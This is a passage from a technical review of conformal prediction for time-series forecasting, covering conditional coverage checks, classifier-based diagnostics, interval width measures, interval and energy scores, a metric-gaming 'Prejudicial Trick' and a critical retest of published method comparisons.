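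The reason is that past data can't rule out a peculiar exception. Suppose temperature is one of the forecaster's inputs, and tomorrow's will be 17.3482 degrees, which no past day matched exactly. Imagine a second world, identical except within a tiny range around 17.3482 degrees, where sales are equally likely to be anything from zero to a billion loaves. If the range is narrow enough, the shop's records will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, so the method must return the same interval in both. To have 90% coverage at that temperature in the second world, the interval must on average contain 90% of the values up to a billion. The same argument works for any larger number, so the interval's expected length has no limit.

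The ten-sided die fits this theorem neatly. Its coverage is exactly 90% for every x, whatever the distribution, and its expected length is infinite.

A weaker requirement still makes intervals much wider. Barber and colleagues consider coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without specifying the groups in advance. An ordinary interval with coverage 1 − αδ achieves this. It misses at most a share αδ of all cases, so even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, the miss rate there is at most α. For 90% coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of the cases, this takes 99% intervals, which are 57% wider than 90% intervals if errors are normally distributed. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

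The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as the day of the week. If the chain names non-overlapping groups in advance, it can run split conformal prediction separately in each and get at least 90% coverage in every group. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases per group, so the method suits broad groups, such as village or city shops, better than narrow ones, such as one shop on rainy public holidays. For overlapping groups, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that one method with a guarantee can give very wide intervals with coverage above the target.

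### Checks by step, period and kind of case

No method can guarantee coverage in every case, so users have to choose which cases to check. For a multi-step forecast, the first split is by step, with one coverage curve for each step of the horizon. The worst step tends to look bad even when coverage is correct at every step. With 80 test series and 25 steps, if true coverage were exactly 90% at every step and the estimates were independent across steps, the lowest estimate would average about 83%.

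#### By period

Splitting by period matters most for methods that correct themselves. ACI limits excess misses, so its coverage over several years stays close to 90% or higher for any data, and measuring it mainly checks that the code is correct. Coverage over a moving window is more informative. If misses are independent, a 50-day window has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so only a large drop stands out. The 500-day windows that Gibbs and Candès used for stock volatility have a standard error of 1.3 points, but averaging over that many days can hide a bad month.

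Stocker and colleagues simulated an abrupt change in the data. Each series had 900 points, with 300 each for training, calibration and testing. The target coverage was 90% for one-step forecasts, and they repeated the experiment 50 times. Three of the four kinds of series were stationary. In the fourth, the mean jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the first test point and stayed there. The forecaster was a linear regression on past values, trained once.

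On the stationary series, split conformal prediction, ACI, EnbPI and weighted versions of split conformal all had coverage close to 90%, with EnbPI giving the widest intervals. A version that worked with blocks of two or three points fell short of 90% even on these series. After the jump, ordinary split conformal covered about 84% of outcomes, and a version that used only the last 50 calibration errors covered 81%. ACI, EnbPI and the two versions that gave recent calibration errors gradually more weight stayed at or near 90%.

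The drop for split conformal prediction is far too large to be due to chance, since the standard error over 50 runs is about 0.35 points if the misses in a run are independent. The drop is smaller than the one to 74% calculated earlier for a forecast that does not adjust for such a shift, presumably because the regression's inputs soon included values from after the jump.

The recovery of the other methods is harder to accept as described. The calibration set ended just before the jump, so giving more weight to its latest errors can't reveal the change. ACI could react, but only slightly at its smallest step size, 0.001. If it missed 16% of outcomes, as split conformal prediction did, it would have 18 excess misses after 300 forecasts. Its working level would then have fallen only from 0.100 to 0.082, which widens the intervals very little. Perhaps the code differed from the description,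 for example by adding new errors to the calibration set. Repeating the simulation and plotting coverage by time since the jump would help a user choose between these methods, because an average over all 300 test points combines the first days, when no method can have adapted, with the last ones.

#### By kind of case

He and Yang's experiments show how much variation in coverage an overall average can hide. They ran 100 independent simulations for each setting, with a 90% coverage target. Each series had 5,000 points, with the last 1,000 used for testing. They divided the test points into regions by the forecaster's inputs and computed coverage in each.

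In one setting, the forecaster has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.5 plus three times their product, so forecasting is hardest when both are high. For one-step forecasts, split conformal prediction covered 89.8% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% when both inputs were low, about 95% when only one was high, and 70.6% when both were high. ACI and EnbPI showed nearly the same pattern. TRACK, the one-step counterpart of TRACK-J, uses the same weighting by similar conditions and covered between 89.3% and 90.0% in all four regions. Its intervals were also 9% narrower on average, because it did not make them wider than necessary in the easy cases.

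The failure also occurs with whole paths. Their hardest setting combines a very irregular relationship between input and outcome with noise whose size changes over time, and they divided the range of the single input into three parts of equal width. Over three steps, a Bonferroni baseline gave these results next to TRACK-J:

| Share of paths fully covered, target 90% | Overall | Low input | Middle input | High input |
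|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni baseline | 91.6% | 67.6% | 95.6% | 69.1% |
| TRACK-J | 89.2% | 84.9% | 89.7% | 87.2% |

The baseline has slightly better overall coverage than TRACK-J, but it misses nearly a third of the paths at each end of the input range. These figures imply that only about 15% of the test points lie in the two outer parts, so they have little effect on the average. The forecaster learns from the latest 100 points, few of which have extreme inputs, so its errors on those inputs are probably larger. TRACK-J still covers less than 90% of the paths at each end.

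In this setting, TRACK-J's better regional coverage came with a larger mean region size, 113 against the baseline's 39, although its median size was smaller, 32 against 39. When few past cases resemble the present one, a single extreme error can set the threshold and make the region enormous. He and Yang regard the median as the better summary, but a user who has to act on every forecast would also care about the enormous regions.

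At ten steps the baseline's regional gaps shrink, with coverage of 76.9% and 86.2% at the two ends. In the two-input setting, its coverage when both inputs are high rises from 82.4% over three steps to 88.4% over ten. He and Yang group paths only by the first step's input, which in the two-input setting carries no information about later inputs. For longer horizons, a check should use groups that matter for the whole path, such as weeks that contain a public holiday.

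A single score summarises coverage across regions by averaging the absolute gaps between each region's coverage and 90%. Even a perfect method would score about 1.5 percentage points with 250 test points per region, because the expected gap from chance alone is about 0.8 standard errors. In the setting where forecasting is equally hard everywhere, the methods with about 90% overall coverage all scored between 1.4 and 1.6 points, about what a perfect method would score. In the two-input setting, split conformal prediction scored 9.5 points and TRACK scored 1.5, so TRACK had no regional failure that this experiment could detect.

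### Training a classifier to find the failures

Checking by group works only if someone thinks of the right groups. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use a classifier to search for them. They call their measure the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) and published it with several older measures in the software package covmetrics.

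If coverage is 90% for every input, the best prediction of whether a given region will contain its outcome is always a 90% probability. If some classifier does better than this on data it hasn't seen, coverage must depend on the input.

1. For each test case, record the inputs and whether the region contained the outcome.
2. Divide the test cases into, say, five parts.
3. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict the chance of a hit from the inputs.
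4. Score the classifier's predictions on the part it hasn't seen, and score the constant prediction 1 − α on the same cases.
5. The average advantage of the classifier over the constant is the ERT.

The scoring rule must give the best expected score for predicting the true probability. L₁-ERT, the version Braun and colleagues recommend, uses only whether the classifier's prediction is above or below 90%. If it is above, a hit scores 0.1 and a miss scores −0.9. If it is below, a hit scores −0.1 and a miss scores 0.9. A constant prediction of 90% always scores zero.

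The bakery's intervals covered 93% of outcomes on six days of the week and 71% on Saturdays. A classifier that has learned this predicts coverage above 90% on the six days and scores 0.93 × 0.1 − 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.03 per case. On Saturdays it predicts coverage below 90% and scores 0.29 × 0.9 − 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.19. Its average score over the week is 0.053, which equals the average absolute difference between coverage and 90%. Of this average, 0.026 comes from too much coverage and 0.027 from too little.

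A classifier that learned less would score lower, so the expected ERT never exceeds the true average distance. If coverage is 90% everywhere, any classifier scores zero on average, so ERT doesn't have the upward bias of averaged absolute gaps.

Braun and colleagues tested it on simulated data with eight inputs, of which only one affected the size of the noise. They compared constant-width conformal intervals, whose coverage varied with that input, with ideal intervals that had 90% coverage everywhere. These are the results with 1,500 test cases:

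| Measure | Constant width | Ideal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 | Tells them apart; the true distances are 0.098 and 0 |
| Average gap between groups | 0.016 | 0.014 | Misses the failure |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the input space | 74% | 79% | Reports a failure in both |

The software formed the groups by clustering the inputs, and with eight inputs the clusters had little to do with the one input that mattered. With about 300 cases per group, chance alone gives a gap of 0.014. The worst-slice measure searches many slices for the lowest coverage, so it always finds a slice with low coverage. Even with 50,000 test cases, the ideal intervals failed this measure. Measures that compare coverage with region size couldn't detect the problem, since every constant-width interval has the same size.

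They compared classifiers on eight real data sets by the share of the largest detected L₁-ERT that each recovered. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered 69% on average. A strong neural network for tabular data recovered 73% but needed a graphics processor to run quickly. Dividing the inputs into clusters recovered only 34%. They suggest LightGBM as the default.

The procedure needs some changes for forecasts because Braun and colleagues assume independent test cases and divide them at random. When seven-day paths overlap, one badly forecast Wednesday can cause misses in up to seven neighbouring paths, and a random division puts some of them in the training parts and others in the part being scored. A classifier whose inputs include recent sales could then identify the episode and appear to predict misses, even if coverage doesn't depend on anything known in advance. Cutting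 the record into consecutive stretches, with a gap of at least one horizon between training and scoring, avoids this.

The classifier can also detect only the coverage failures that its inputs help predict. The ten-sided die gets an ERT of zero if the inputs are the weather and the day of the week, because its coverage is 90% in all conditions. Adding the width of the region as an input makes the failure detectable. For a seven-day forecast, other useful inputs are the step, the time since the last public holiday, and whether the previous forecasts whose outcomes are already known were misses. An ERT near zero may still mean only that the test set was small or the classifier weak.

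## Measuring size, and scoring size and coverage together

Intervals can pass every coverage check and still be wider than necessary. The size of an interval is its upper limit minus its lower limit. Summarising sizes across days, steps and quantities in a single number requires choices, some of which can reverse a comparison between methods.

### Widths, areas and volumes

Most studies report the mean width, and some add the median. A few enormous regions can dominate the mean, as they did for He and Yang's method TRACK-J, but they hardly affect the median.

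The choice between mean and median size can change which method looks best. Dheur and colleagues compared joint regions for several outcomes on 13 data sets. The method with the smallest mean size includes every combination of outcomes whose predicted probability density is above a fixed threshold, the same for all cases. Another method sets the threshold separately for each case, so that each region should have the stated coverage. It had a smaller median size, and its conditional coverage was among the best, while that of the fixed threshold was among the worst. A fixed threshold gives smaller regions in the most uncertain cases, where extra coverage adds the most size, so a small mean can be a sign that a method covers those cases too rarely.

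Adding sizes over the horizon gives the late steps most of the weight. Suppose a vehicle's position error grows in proportion to the number of steps ahead, so the area of the circle around each forecast position grows with the square of that number. Over 25 steps, the last five circles make up 48% of the total area and the first five only 1%. A method could double the area of the first five circles, shrink that of the last five by 3% and still have the smaller total, although a driver probably cares most about the next few steps.

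In *conformalForecast*, Wang and Girolimetto (2026) put 90% intervals around the market operator's forecasts of Australian electricity prices 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead, with about 2,400 test forecasts per step from April 2026. For New South Wales, the mean width over the four steps was 53.0 dollars per megawatt-hour with split conformal prediction and 52.8 with conformal PID control, which moves the limits after each miss. These means were nearly equal even though the PID intervals were 32% narrower at 15 minutes and 20% wider at 60 minutes. Reporting the width at each step shows such differences.

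The choice of units can cause similar trouble. Suppose method A gives a shop intervals 80 loaves wide for sales and 300 euros wide for revenue, and method B gives intervals 100 loaves and 270 euros wide. The widths add up to 380 for A and 370 for B, so B looks better. If we measure revenue in hundreds of euros, the sums are 83 and 102.7, and A looks better.

Comparing regions by volume doesn't depend on the units in this way. Multiplying the widths gives 24,000 for A and 27,000 for B, and a change of units divides both by the same number. But volumes are hard to interpret over long horizons. A box that is 10% wider at each of 25 steps has 10.8 times the volume. The k-th root of the volume, often called the root volume, is easier to interpret. For a box it is the geometric mean of the widths, so it is 10% larger in this example. It is uninformative when one width is zero. If a shop is closed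 on Sundays, the correct interval for Sunday's bread sales contains only zero, so the root volume for the week is zero however wide the other six intervals are.

*Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) measures the size of a band around a path of electricity prices by its average width per step, which is the band's area divided by its number of dimensions. This works well when every step has the same unit, although later steps contribute more to the average if their intervals are wider.

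Infinite intervals are the easiest way to get a misleading average width. On the artificial series whose errors grow every day, dropping ACI's infinite intervals before averaging would give a modest mean width alongside 90% coverage, although all the coverage comes from the dropped intervals.

Wang and Girolimetto keep the infinite values. ACI issued at least one infinite interval in four of their five regions, so its mean width in those regions is infinite. Its median width is finite, and in Queensland it is the second smallest of the five methods. We can also count infinite intervals separately, or replace each one with the widest range that makes sense, such as zero to the largest number of loaves the ovens can bake.

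### Comparing sizes at the same achieved coverage

Any method can make its regions smaller by covering less, so sizes can be compared fairly only between regions with similar coverage on test data. Two methods that both target 90% coverage may achieve 91% and 87%. Similarly, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2006), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose making weather forecast distributions as narrow as possible, subject to calibration.

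If forecast errors are normally distributed, lowering an interval's coverage from 90% to 89% makes it 2.8% narrower. Going from 95% to 94% makes it 4.0% narrower, and going from 99% to 98% makes it 9.7% narrower. With 500 independent test cases, measured coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is too large to tell whether a method with 3% narrower intervals is more efficient or just covers one point less.

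When the achieved coverage differs, we can still compare efficiency.

1. Run each method at several stated levels, such as 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%.
2. At each level, record the achieved coverage and the mean width.
3. Plot width against achieved coverage, with one curve for each method.
4. Compare the heights of the curves at the same achieved coverage.

The method with the lower curve is more efficient, but it may still be invalid, because a baker who asks for 90% coverage may get less.

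### The interval score

The interval score, also called the Winkler score after Robert Winkler, who described it in 1972, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval).

The score is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the interval. That distance is zero if the outcome is inside, and lower scores are better. With α = 0.1, the factor 2/α is 20. The bakery's interval from 167 to 253 loaves scores 86 if the shop sells 240. If it sells 260, which is 7 loaves above the interval, the score is 86 + 20 × 7 = 226. An interval covering the entire number line has an infinite score, and a forecast of a single number scores 20 times its error.

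The factor 2/α makes honest limits the best choice. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper limit u by one loaf. The width always grows by 1, and the penalty falls by about 2/α whenever the outcome is above u. The change in the expected score is therefore about

1 − (2/α) × P(outcome above u).

This is negative, which is an improvement, while the outcome has more than an α/2 chance of being above u, and positive once that chance is below α/2. The best upper limit is therefore the value that the outcome exceeds with probability α/2. By the same argument, the best lower limit is the value that the outcome falls below with probability α/2. For a 90% interval, these are the true 95% and 5% quantiles.

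A score with this property is called proper, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. In *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, Lindgren (2026) explains that understating or overstating uncertainty gives no advantage on average under such a score. His account draws on a 2007 paper by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery that set out much of the theory.

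The expected interval score is best when the limits are the true quantiles given what the forecaster knows, so the score also reveals some failures of conditional coverage. One example is the bakery with errors three times larger on Saturdays, where the narrowest schedule with 90% average coverage covered only 71% of Saturdays.

| Schedule | Average coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
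|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every day | 90% | 42.3 | 53.0 |
| Narrowest on average | 90% | 40.3 | 57.7 |

The second schedule's score is 9% worse because the penalties for large misses on Saturdays outweigh the benefit of its narrower intervals. Someone comparing only average coverage and average width would still choose it.

#### The scaled version

The interval score has the units of the data, so a busy shop gets higher scores than a quiet one. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS), which the organisers of the M4 forecasting competition used to compare methods on 100,000 series, divides the average score by the average size of past changes:

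MSIS = (mean interval score) / (mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| in the training data).

Here m is the length of the season, so m = 7 for daily sales with a weekly pattern. The denominator is then the average error of forecasting each day with the value from a week earlier. In Wang and Girolimetto's study, split conformal prediction scored 89.1 in New South Wales, with an MSIS of 3.88, and 195.3 in South Australia, with an MSIS of 3.14. Dividing each score by its MSIS gives a denominator about 2.7 times as large in South Australia, so the intervals there were better relative to the usual price movements. The MSIS breaks down for a series that hardly changed in training, because the denominator is then close to zero.

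#### What the interval score leaves out

A forecaster can get a good interval score even when its intervals cover too little, so coverage needs to be checked separately. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 8 loaves and its nominal 90% intervals cover 80%, while another's errors have a standard deviation of 10 loaves and its intervals cover exactly 90%. If the errors are normally distributed, the first scores 35.7 and the second 41.3. The first has the better (lower) score because its errors are smaller, even though its intervals fall short of 90% coverage.

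The score also assumes that the user wants equal tails, with as many misses above the interval as below it. If the outcome is skewed, the shortest interval with 90% coverage has unequal tails. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the shortest interval runs from 0 to 2.30, while the equal-tailed interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 and is 28% wider. The equal-tailed interval still has the lower, and therefore better, score (3.97 against 4.30) because it extends further into the long upper tail, where misses are large. A baker who dislikes large misses would also prefer it, but one who cares only about the number of misses might prefer the shorter interval.

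At high coverage levels, the interval score depends on very few cases. For a 99% interval, it multiplies the distance of each miss by 200, so one large miss can decide a comparison between two methods. The score also applies to only one level at a time. The continuous ranked probability score in effect combines the penalties at all levels, but it requires a full predicted distribution.

The largest gap in daily scoring is that it doesn't measure coverage of whole paths. Each day is scored separately, so the seven-day average is the same whether the misses fall together in one week or are spread over many. The average also favours the wrong region when the goal is to cover the whole path. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a box that covers 90% of seven-day paths extends 2.43 on each side of the forecast. At α = 0.1, its average daily score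 is 4.97, worse than the 4.13 for ordinary daily 90% intervals, which cover only 48% of paths.

### A score for whole paths

The energy score extends the same idea to paths. It needs a forecaster that can simulate many possible futures, each a complete path of k values. If X and X′ are two paths drawn at random from the forecast, and y is the path that really happened, the score is

(mean distance from X to y) − ½ × (mean distance from X to X′).

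The distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at the k steps. Lower scores are better. The score subtracts half the average distance between simulated paths because, without this term, the best forecast would be a single central path repeated many times.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, notes that the energy score is strictly proper, so only the true distribution of paths has the best expected score. The variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of steps, isn't strictly proper.

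The energy score detects wrong dependence between steps only weakly. Suppose the errors at two steps each have a standard deviation of 1 and are always equal, but the forecaster simulates them as independent. This is the largest mistake a forecaster can make by assuming independence, and it puts most of the simulated paths where no outcome can occur. Yet it raises the expected energy score only from 0.80 to 0.86, or 7%. Simulating perfectly correlated errors with standard deviations about 60% too large would raise the score by the same amount. In a small test, chance could easily hide the difference.

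The electricity-price paper therefore uses four whole-path scores. It reports that the energy score has less power to detect wrong dependence than the logarithmic score or the Dawid–Sebastiani score, with the variogram score in between. The logarithmic score uses the forecast's density at the outcome, while the Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means and covariances. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) tests five scores against 19 types of forecasting error to find where each is reliable. *Forecasting* recommends using several scores and also checking single steps and pairs of steps.

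All of these scores apply to distributions of paths. A box or ellipsoid from a conformal method isn't a distribution, so its user still has to report whole-path coverage and size separately, and compare sizes at the same achieved coverage.

### Shorter intervals by coin toss

Even with equal coverage, a shorter average length may not make intervals more useful. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a method called the Prejudicial Trick, illustrated by an example with two doctors. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three patients in four, chosen at random, "zero to five years", and tells the rest "zero to zero". Bob's intervals also contain 0.75 × 80% = 60% of recovery times, but their average length is 3.75 years instead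 of 4.

The trick works with any conformal method.

1. Choose a probability p between 1 − α and 1, such as 0.95.
2. For each new case, draw a random number. With probability 1 − p, return an empty region or, for a numerical forecast, an interval that contains only the forecast itself.
3. Otherwise, return the method's usual interval at the higher level (1 − α)/p. For α = 0.1 and p = 0.95, this is 94.7%.

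Overall coverage is p × (1 − α)/p = 1 − α. If the original method has the right coverage for every kind of case, so does the trick, because the random draw does not depend on the case.

The average length falls if widening the remaining intervals costs less than collapsing the others saves. Whether this happens depends on the distribution of the errors. Suppose the absolute errors S lie between 0 and 1, with

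P(S ≤ r) = r².

A 90% interval then extends √0.9 = 0.949 on each side, so its length is 1.90. With the trick, 5% of the intervals have length zero and the other 95% extend √(0.9/0.95) = 0.973 on each side, which gives them a length of 1.947. The average length is therefore 0.95 × 1.947 = 1.85.

The interval score also depends on the average distance by which outcomes miss the interval, counting covered outcomes as zero. For an interval that extends r on each side, this distance is 2/3 − r + r³/3. For the ordinary interval it is 0.0026, and 20 times that adds 0.05 to the length, for a score of 1.95. With the trick, the wider intervals score 1.96 on average. A collapsed interval misses by the whole error, which averages 2/3, so it scores 20 × 2/3 = 13.3. The trick's average score is therefore 0.95 × 1.96 + 0.05 × 13.3 = 2.53.

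| Errors | Method | Coverage | Average length | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(S ≤ r) = r² | Ordinary | 90% | 1.90 | 1.95 |
| P(S ≤ r) = r² | With the trick | 90% | 1.85 | 2.53 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Ordinary | 90% | 3.29 | 4.13 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | With the trick | 90% | 3.68 | 4.86 |

The trick fails for normally distributed errors, making the intervals 12% longer on average. The width needed for extra coverage rises quickly in the tail of a normal distribution, and Min and colleagues prove that the trick then lengthens the intervals at every α and p.

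#### How the trick did on real data

They tested the trick on ten regression data sets with α = 0.1 and p = 0.95, averaging over five random seeds. They report that it shortened the intervals on nine of the ten while coverage stayed at about 90%. The reduction was 3% to 5% on four data sets and about 1% on four others. On the ninth, a set of Facebook comment counts, the average length fell from 20.81 to 20.80, a drop far smaller than the standard error of 0.18.

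They also added a constant bias to every forecast to imitate a badly specified model. On the bike-rental data, the bias was 10 and the ordinary interval extended 10.23 on each side, so nearly all of its width made up for the bias. Raising the level to 94.7% then barely lengthens the intervals, while collapsing one interval in twenty cuts the average length by close to 5%. Measuring the average error on separate data and subtracting it would shrink the intervals to a small fraction of their length. The experiment shows that average length is easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show how often the trick would work with unbiased forecasters.

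Min and colleagues don't report interval scores, but we can estimate how the trick affects them for the bike rentals. A collapsed interval misses by about 10, so it scores about 200. With one such interval in twenty, the average score rises by about 10, while the trick shortens the average interval by only 0.87.

Checking coverage by group wouldn't reveal the trick, and may even make it look better than ordinary intervals. In one group of a medical-spending survey, ordinary intervals covered 75.5% of outcomes and the trick's intervals covered 81.8%. When a group's coverage is low, the higher level raises it more than the collapsed intervals lower it. Grouping cases by interval width, as recommended earlier, does reveal the trick, because the collapsed intervals cover almost nothing.

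#### Interval stability

Min and colleagues propose a measure called interval stability to detect such randomness. It is the variance of the interval's length over repeated runs of the method on the same case with the same calibration data, averaged over the cases. Despite the name, a higher value means less stable intervals. The value is zero for ordinary split conformal prediction and 0.95 × 0.05 × 1.947² = 0.18 for the trick in the example with P(S ≤ r) = r².

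The measure detects randomness, which isn't always a fault. The researchers tested a method that trains a model of the error size and scales each interval by it. Retraining that model gives slightly different intervals each time. On data about blog comments, the method's value on the measure was 1.41, higher than the trick's 1.23. The researchers say this doesn't mean the method's shorter intervals come from a trick. But anyone who retrains such a model many times and reports only the run with the shortest intervals is cherry-picking.

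A value of zero doesn't prove that the intervals are good either. If the software collapsed the interval for every twentieth shop on an alphabetical list, it would return the same intervals on every run and pass the test, with about the same average length as the random version. The interval score would still be much worse.

The published values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. On the bike-rental data, the trick's wider intervals were about 20.6 long, which should give a value near 20, but the table lists 0.58. Perhaps that experiment used no added bias or a different scale. The measure is a variance, so it changes with the square of the units. Values are therefore comparable only when they come from the same data set and use the same units.

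### When width and score disagree

Methods that reach their target coverage can also rank differently by width than by score. These are Wang and Girolimetto's results for New South Wales, pooled over the four steps. All five methods used the same price forecasts.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Median width | Interval score | MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.5% | 53.0 | 49.6 | 89.1 | 3.88 |
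| Split conformal, recent errors weighted more | 90.5% | 59.4 | 57.2 | 96.6 | 4.21 |
| ACI | 89.9% | 55.9 | 50.1 | 94.7 | 4.12 |
| Conformal PID control | 89.0% | 52.8 | 52.3 | 94.5 | 4.14 |
| AcMCP | 88.9% | 47.2 | 46.5 | 90.2 | 3.93 |

AcMCP, which adds a prediction of the next error to feedback from past misses, has the narrowest intervals, on average 11% narrower than those of split conformal prediction. But split conformal prediction has the best interval score and MSIS. Wang is a co-author of AcMCP, so the authors had no obvious reason to favour split conformal prediction, the simpler method.

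Subtracting the mean width from the score leaves the penalty for misses, which is 36.1 for split conformal prediction and 43.0 for AcMCP. Dividing this penalty by 20 and by the share of misses gives an average miss of about 19 dollars for both methods. AcMCP had about 17% more misses, and the added penalty was slightly larger than the reduction in mean width.

AcMCP's intervals are narrower partly because their coverage is lower. Reducing coverage from 90.5% to 88.9% would make intervals 4% to 5% narrower if the errors were normally distributed, and nearly 7% narrower if they followed a Laplace distribution. The rest of the difference in width may be a real improvement, but confirming that would require comparing the methods at equal achieved coverage.

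Evidence from the other regions is mixed. AcMCP had the smallest mean width in all five regions and the best score in three of them, Queensland, Tasmania and Victoria, although its lead in Victoria was small (72.5 against 72.7). In South Australia, the weighted version of split conformal prediction had the best score, 180.9 against AcMCP's 186.1, even though its intervals were 24% wider. Its coverage was 89.8%, one percentage point higher than AcMCP's.

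The differences in score are small, and the study gives no standard errors for them. The forecasts cover less than one month, and those made within an hour of each other predict some of the same prices. Lindgren advises comparing two methods by the difference in their scores on each test case, because a price spike raises both scores and would otherwise add noise. Resampling these differences in blocks of a day or more, as described earlier for coverage, would show whether a gap of 1.1 in a score of about 90 could be due to chance.

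## Reading a published comparison: the same methods, retested

Most users pick a method from a table in a paper instead of comparing methods themselves, and often the paper proposes one of the methods in the table. Sun and Yu published such a table for CopulaCPTS. Pang and Margellos later tested CopulaCPTS and several of the competing methods on three of the same tasks, and on one task their results differ from Sun and Yu's on whether CopulaCPTS reaches its stated coverage.

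Every task has many separate series, and coverage here means whole-path coverage.

- Simulated particles that interact with one another, forecast 25 steps ahead in the plane. One version adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the other 0.05.
- A simulated drone following a path, forecast ten steps ahead in three dimensions.
- Daily COVID-19 cases in UK regions, forecast 50 days ahead from the previous 100.
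- Argoverse, a set of vehicle paths from Miami and Pittsburgh, forecast 30 steps (three seconds) ahead. Only Sun and Yu used this one.

### Two baselines that aren't conformal

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps switching units off during forecasting. The user runs the network many times on the same input and builds a region from the spread of the forecasts. The method approximates a Bayesian analysis that treats the network's weights as uncertain. It has no coverage guarantee, and because the spread reflects uncertainty about the weights, it can leave out the noise in the outcomes.

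In Pang and Margellos's tests on the particle data at the 90% level, dropout's regions had an average area of 2.34 with the small noise and 2.36 with noise five times as large, but their coverage fell from 91.4% to 42.7%. Someone who had tested only with the small noise would have called the method well calibrated.

The blockwise jackknife, which Ahmed Alaa and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2020, estimates what a network would have forecast without one block of its training data, using an approximation to avoid retraining the network for every block. The errors on the left-out blocks help to set the size of the region. English and colleagues point out that the method's theoretical coverage is only 1 − 2α, so a region with a 90% target is guaranteed only 80% coverage.

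### What Sun and Yu reported

These are their results at the 90% level, averaged over three runs. Size is a volume for the drone and an area for the vehicles, and can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Dropout | Jackknife | CF-RNN | CopulaCPTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 84.5%, size 9.6 | 90.8%, size 49.6 | 91.6%, size 32.2 | 90.0%, size 17.1 |
| COVID-19 | 19.1%, size 34 | 79.2%, size 823 | 95.4%, size 610 | 90.5%, size 409 |
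| Argoverse | 27.9%, size 128 | 92.6%, size 881 | 98.8%, size 397 | 90.2%, size 127 |

CopulaCPTS has the smallest regions of the methods that reach 90% coverage on every row. On Argoverse, dropout's regions are the same size as CopulaCPTS's but contain 28% of the paths instead of 90%.

On Argoverse, the methods differ in their forecasting networks as well as their calibration. CF-RNN and CopulaCPTS both used forecasts from LaneGCN, a leading network for predicting vehicle paths. Dropout and the jackknife each need their own network, and for these Sun and Yu used a much smaller one from the official Argoverse baselines. Part of the jackknife's large area may therefore come from worse forecasts.

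The comparison between CF-RNN and CopulaCPTS is fairer because both methods use the same forecaster. In one version of the paper, the CopulaCPTS regions are described as 77% sharper than CF-RNN's, and in another as 40% sharper. The areas in the table are 396.9 for CF-RNN and 126.8 for CopulaCPTS, a reduction of 68%.

A 68% saving is possible only if the forecast errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution. With the Bonferroni correction, each of CF-RNN's 30 circles covers 1 − 0.1/30 = 99.67% of outcomes, while a region that contains 90% of whole paths must cover at least 90% at each step. If errors are normally distributed and equally large in both directions, a 90% circle has 60% less area than a 99.67% circle, so no valid method could save more than 60%. Vehicle forecasts may well have heavier-tailed errors, since most vehicles drive straight on and a few turn unexpectedly.

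Sun and Yu grey out every method whose coverage is below 90%. On Argoverse, this excludes an earlier copula method by Soundouss Messoudi and colleagues, which covered 89.7% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Its area was 107, 15% smaller than CopulaCPTS's. The half-point difference in coverage between the two methods would explain a reduction in area of about 2%.

#### Details in the appendix

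Some of the appendix results weaken the main table's comparison. For the quieter particle task, the main table gives an area of 1.97 for CF-RNN and 1.08 for CopulaCPTS. According to the appendix, the 1.97 comes from a different type of network. With the same network as CopulaCPTS, CF-RNN's area was 1.2, which makes CopulaCPTS's area 10% smaller instead of 45%.

CF-RNN also covered more of the paths, 97.1% against 91.3%. If its errors were normally distributed, lowering its coverage to 91.3% would shrink its regions by 17% to 31%, depending on how strongly the errors at different steps are related. CF-RNN might therefore have the smaller regions at equal coverage on this task.

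Another appendix table compares the methods on the drone task over different horizons. CF-RNN's coverage is 77.8% at five steps and 66.7% at 15, with standard deviations of 19.2 and 0. A method with guaranteed 90% coverage shouldn't do this badly. Three runs with coverage of 66.7%, 66.7% and 100% have a mean of 77.8% and a standard deviation of 19.2, so it looks as if each run used only three test cases. CopulaCPTS's figures, such as 89.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6, can't come from so few cases.

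The appendix also includes a conformal method with ellipsoidal regions, which the main table leaves out. On COVID-19, it covered 93.3% of the paths with regions 43% smaller than those of CopulaCPTS. Its regions were also smaller on the less noisy particle task, but larger on the other three tasks.

#### How much three runs can show

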